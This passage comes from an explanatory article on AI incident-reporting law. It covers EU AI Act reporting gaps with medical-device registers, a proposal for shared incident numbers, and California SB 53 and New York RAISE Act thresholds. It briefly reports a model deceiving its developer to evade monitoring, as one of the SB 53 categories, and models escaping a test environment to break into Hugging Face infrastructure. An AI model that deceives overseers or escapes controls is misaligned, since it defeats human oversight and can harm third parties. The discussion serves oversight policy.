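The facts are the same in the first and third rows, but in the third the woman's death is missing from the AI Act reports. By design, those reports capture no deaths involving medical devices. An analyst who relied on them might conclude that medical AI discriminates but never causes deaths. The device register might record a wrong score without showing that the system scored women lower.

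The incident in the last row does not appear in the AI Act reports. Makers of medical devices have to report only rights infringements under the Act, so the Commission's threshold for those infringements matters more for medical devices than for other systems.

The July 2026 regulation added the EU's AI Office as a recipient of serious-incident reports. Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose AI model must usually report to the Office instead of national authorities. The same applies to systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The Office then passes the information to the member state where the provider or its legal representative is based, which may not be where the harm occurred.

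The regulation also moved AI in machinery largely out of the AI Act. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, including some based on Article 73, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If a factory robot injures a worker and illegally records his conversations, the two harms could then also fall under different laws.

### Linking the reports

Mengesha and colleagues criticise the EU for sending reports to different bodies without requiring anyone to combine or publish them. However, national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so the Commission should be able to compile at least the reports those authorities receive. The larger gap is between AI Act reports and those made under other laws, since a device maker's AI Act report does not have to include a death.

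Without a link between registers, analysts can't count incidents reliably. Suppose the device register has 40 deaths involving AI and the AI Act register has 25 rights infringements, with no duplicates within either. If $L$ incidents appear in both, the number of separate incidents is

$$N = 40 + 25 - L.$$

$L$ could be anything from 0 to 25, so there could be between 40 and 65 incidents, up to 25 of them compound. If 10 reports in one register each shared an incident number with a different report in the other, there would be 55 incidents, 10 of them compound.

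The simplest solution is to have the first authority assign the incident a number, which the provider would quote in every later report. Each form would also need a field for harms reported elsewhere. Matching reports by date would be unreliable, because the triage company discovered the unequal treatment 19 days after it learned of the death. The number should identify the incident rather than the patient, so that authorities can link records without exchanging medical files.

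EU law already provides part of what this would require. Authorities that receive a report of a rights infringement must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators. Under the 2026 regulation, these bodies can also request files held under the AI Act in machine-readable form, and both sides must cooperate. But this right does not cover files held only under medical device law, so an equality regulator investigating the triage system might never see the report of the death.

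### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
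- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Developers have 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

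The first and third categories combine a cause with a harm, so a death alone is not enough. The fourth requires no harm. The triage case would fall outside the law because the company does not develop frontier models. Even if it did, a wrong urgency score would not normally be a loss of control. The same is true of a chatbot that leaks a customer's details to a thief. A suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, like Adam Raine's, involves a frontier developer and a death, but it would probably not qualify either unless regulators treated the chatbot's replies as a loss of control.

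New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses the same definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, so financial loss alone could have met it.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York should extend reporting to the whole supply chain, partly because developers of open-weight models often can't see what happens after others download them. Wider reporting would also help with incidents that cause several kinds of harm, since different organisations may see different harms. A chatbot's developer might discover a leak, while only the customer's bank knows about the theft that followed.

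The European rules may miss serious events too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office and the public. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be.

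### Why the law needs thresholds

A regulator that must act quickly needs a simple test of urgency. Under the AI Act, national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. If they received every complaint about a biased score or a system outage, they might take longer to reach a report about a dangerous triage system.

One sufficiently serious harm is enough for this purpose. The woman's death justifies an urgent investigation whether or not the company has discovered the unequal treatment. Requiring a full list of harms in the first report could delay the warning. The narrow American categories have a similar defence, because legislators designed them to detect catastrophic dangers, not to measure how often AI causes harm.

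Compiling statistics also requires data on harms other than the one that triggered the duty to report, but not within ten days. Under the AI Act's two-stage reporting, the initial report could name the triggering harm, and the complete report could list every known harm, including those below the reporting threshold or already reported under another law. The totals would still cover only incidents with at least one reportable harm.

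Companies may still be reluctant to list a rights infringement, because doing so can amount to admitting they broke the law, whereas reporting a death is not in itself an admission of fault. The form could reduce this reluctance by letting them record an infringement as suspected, much as the AIID records harms as alleged.
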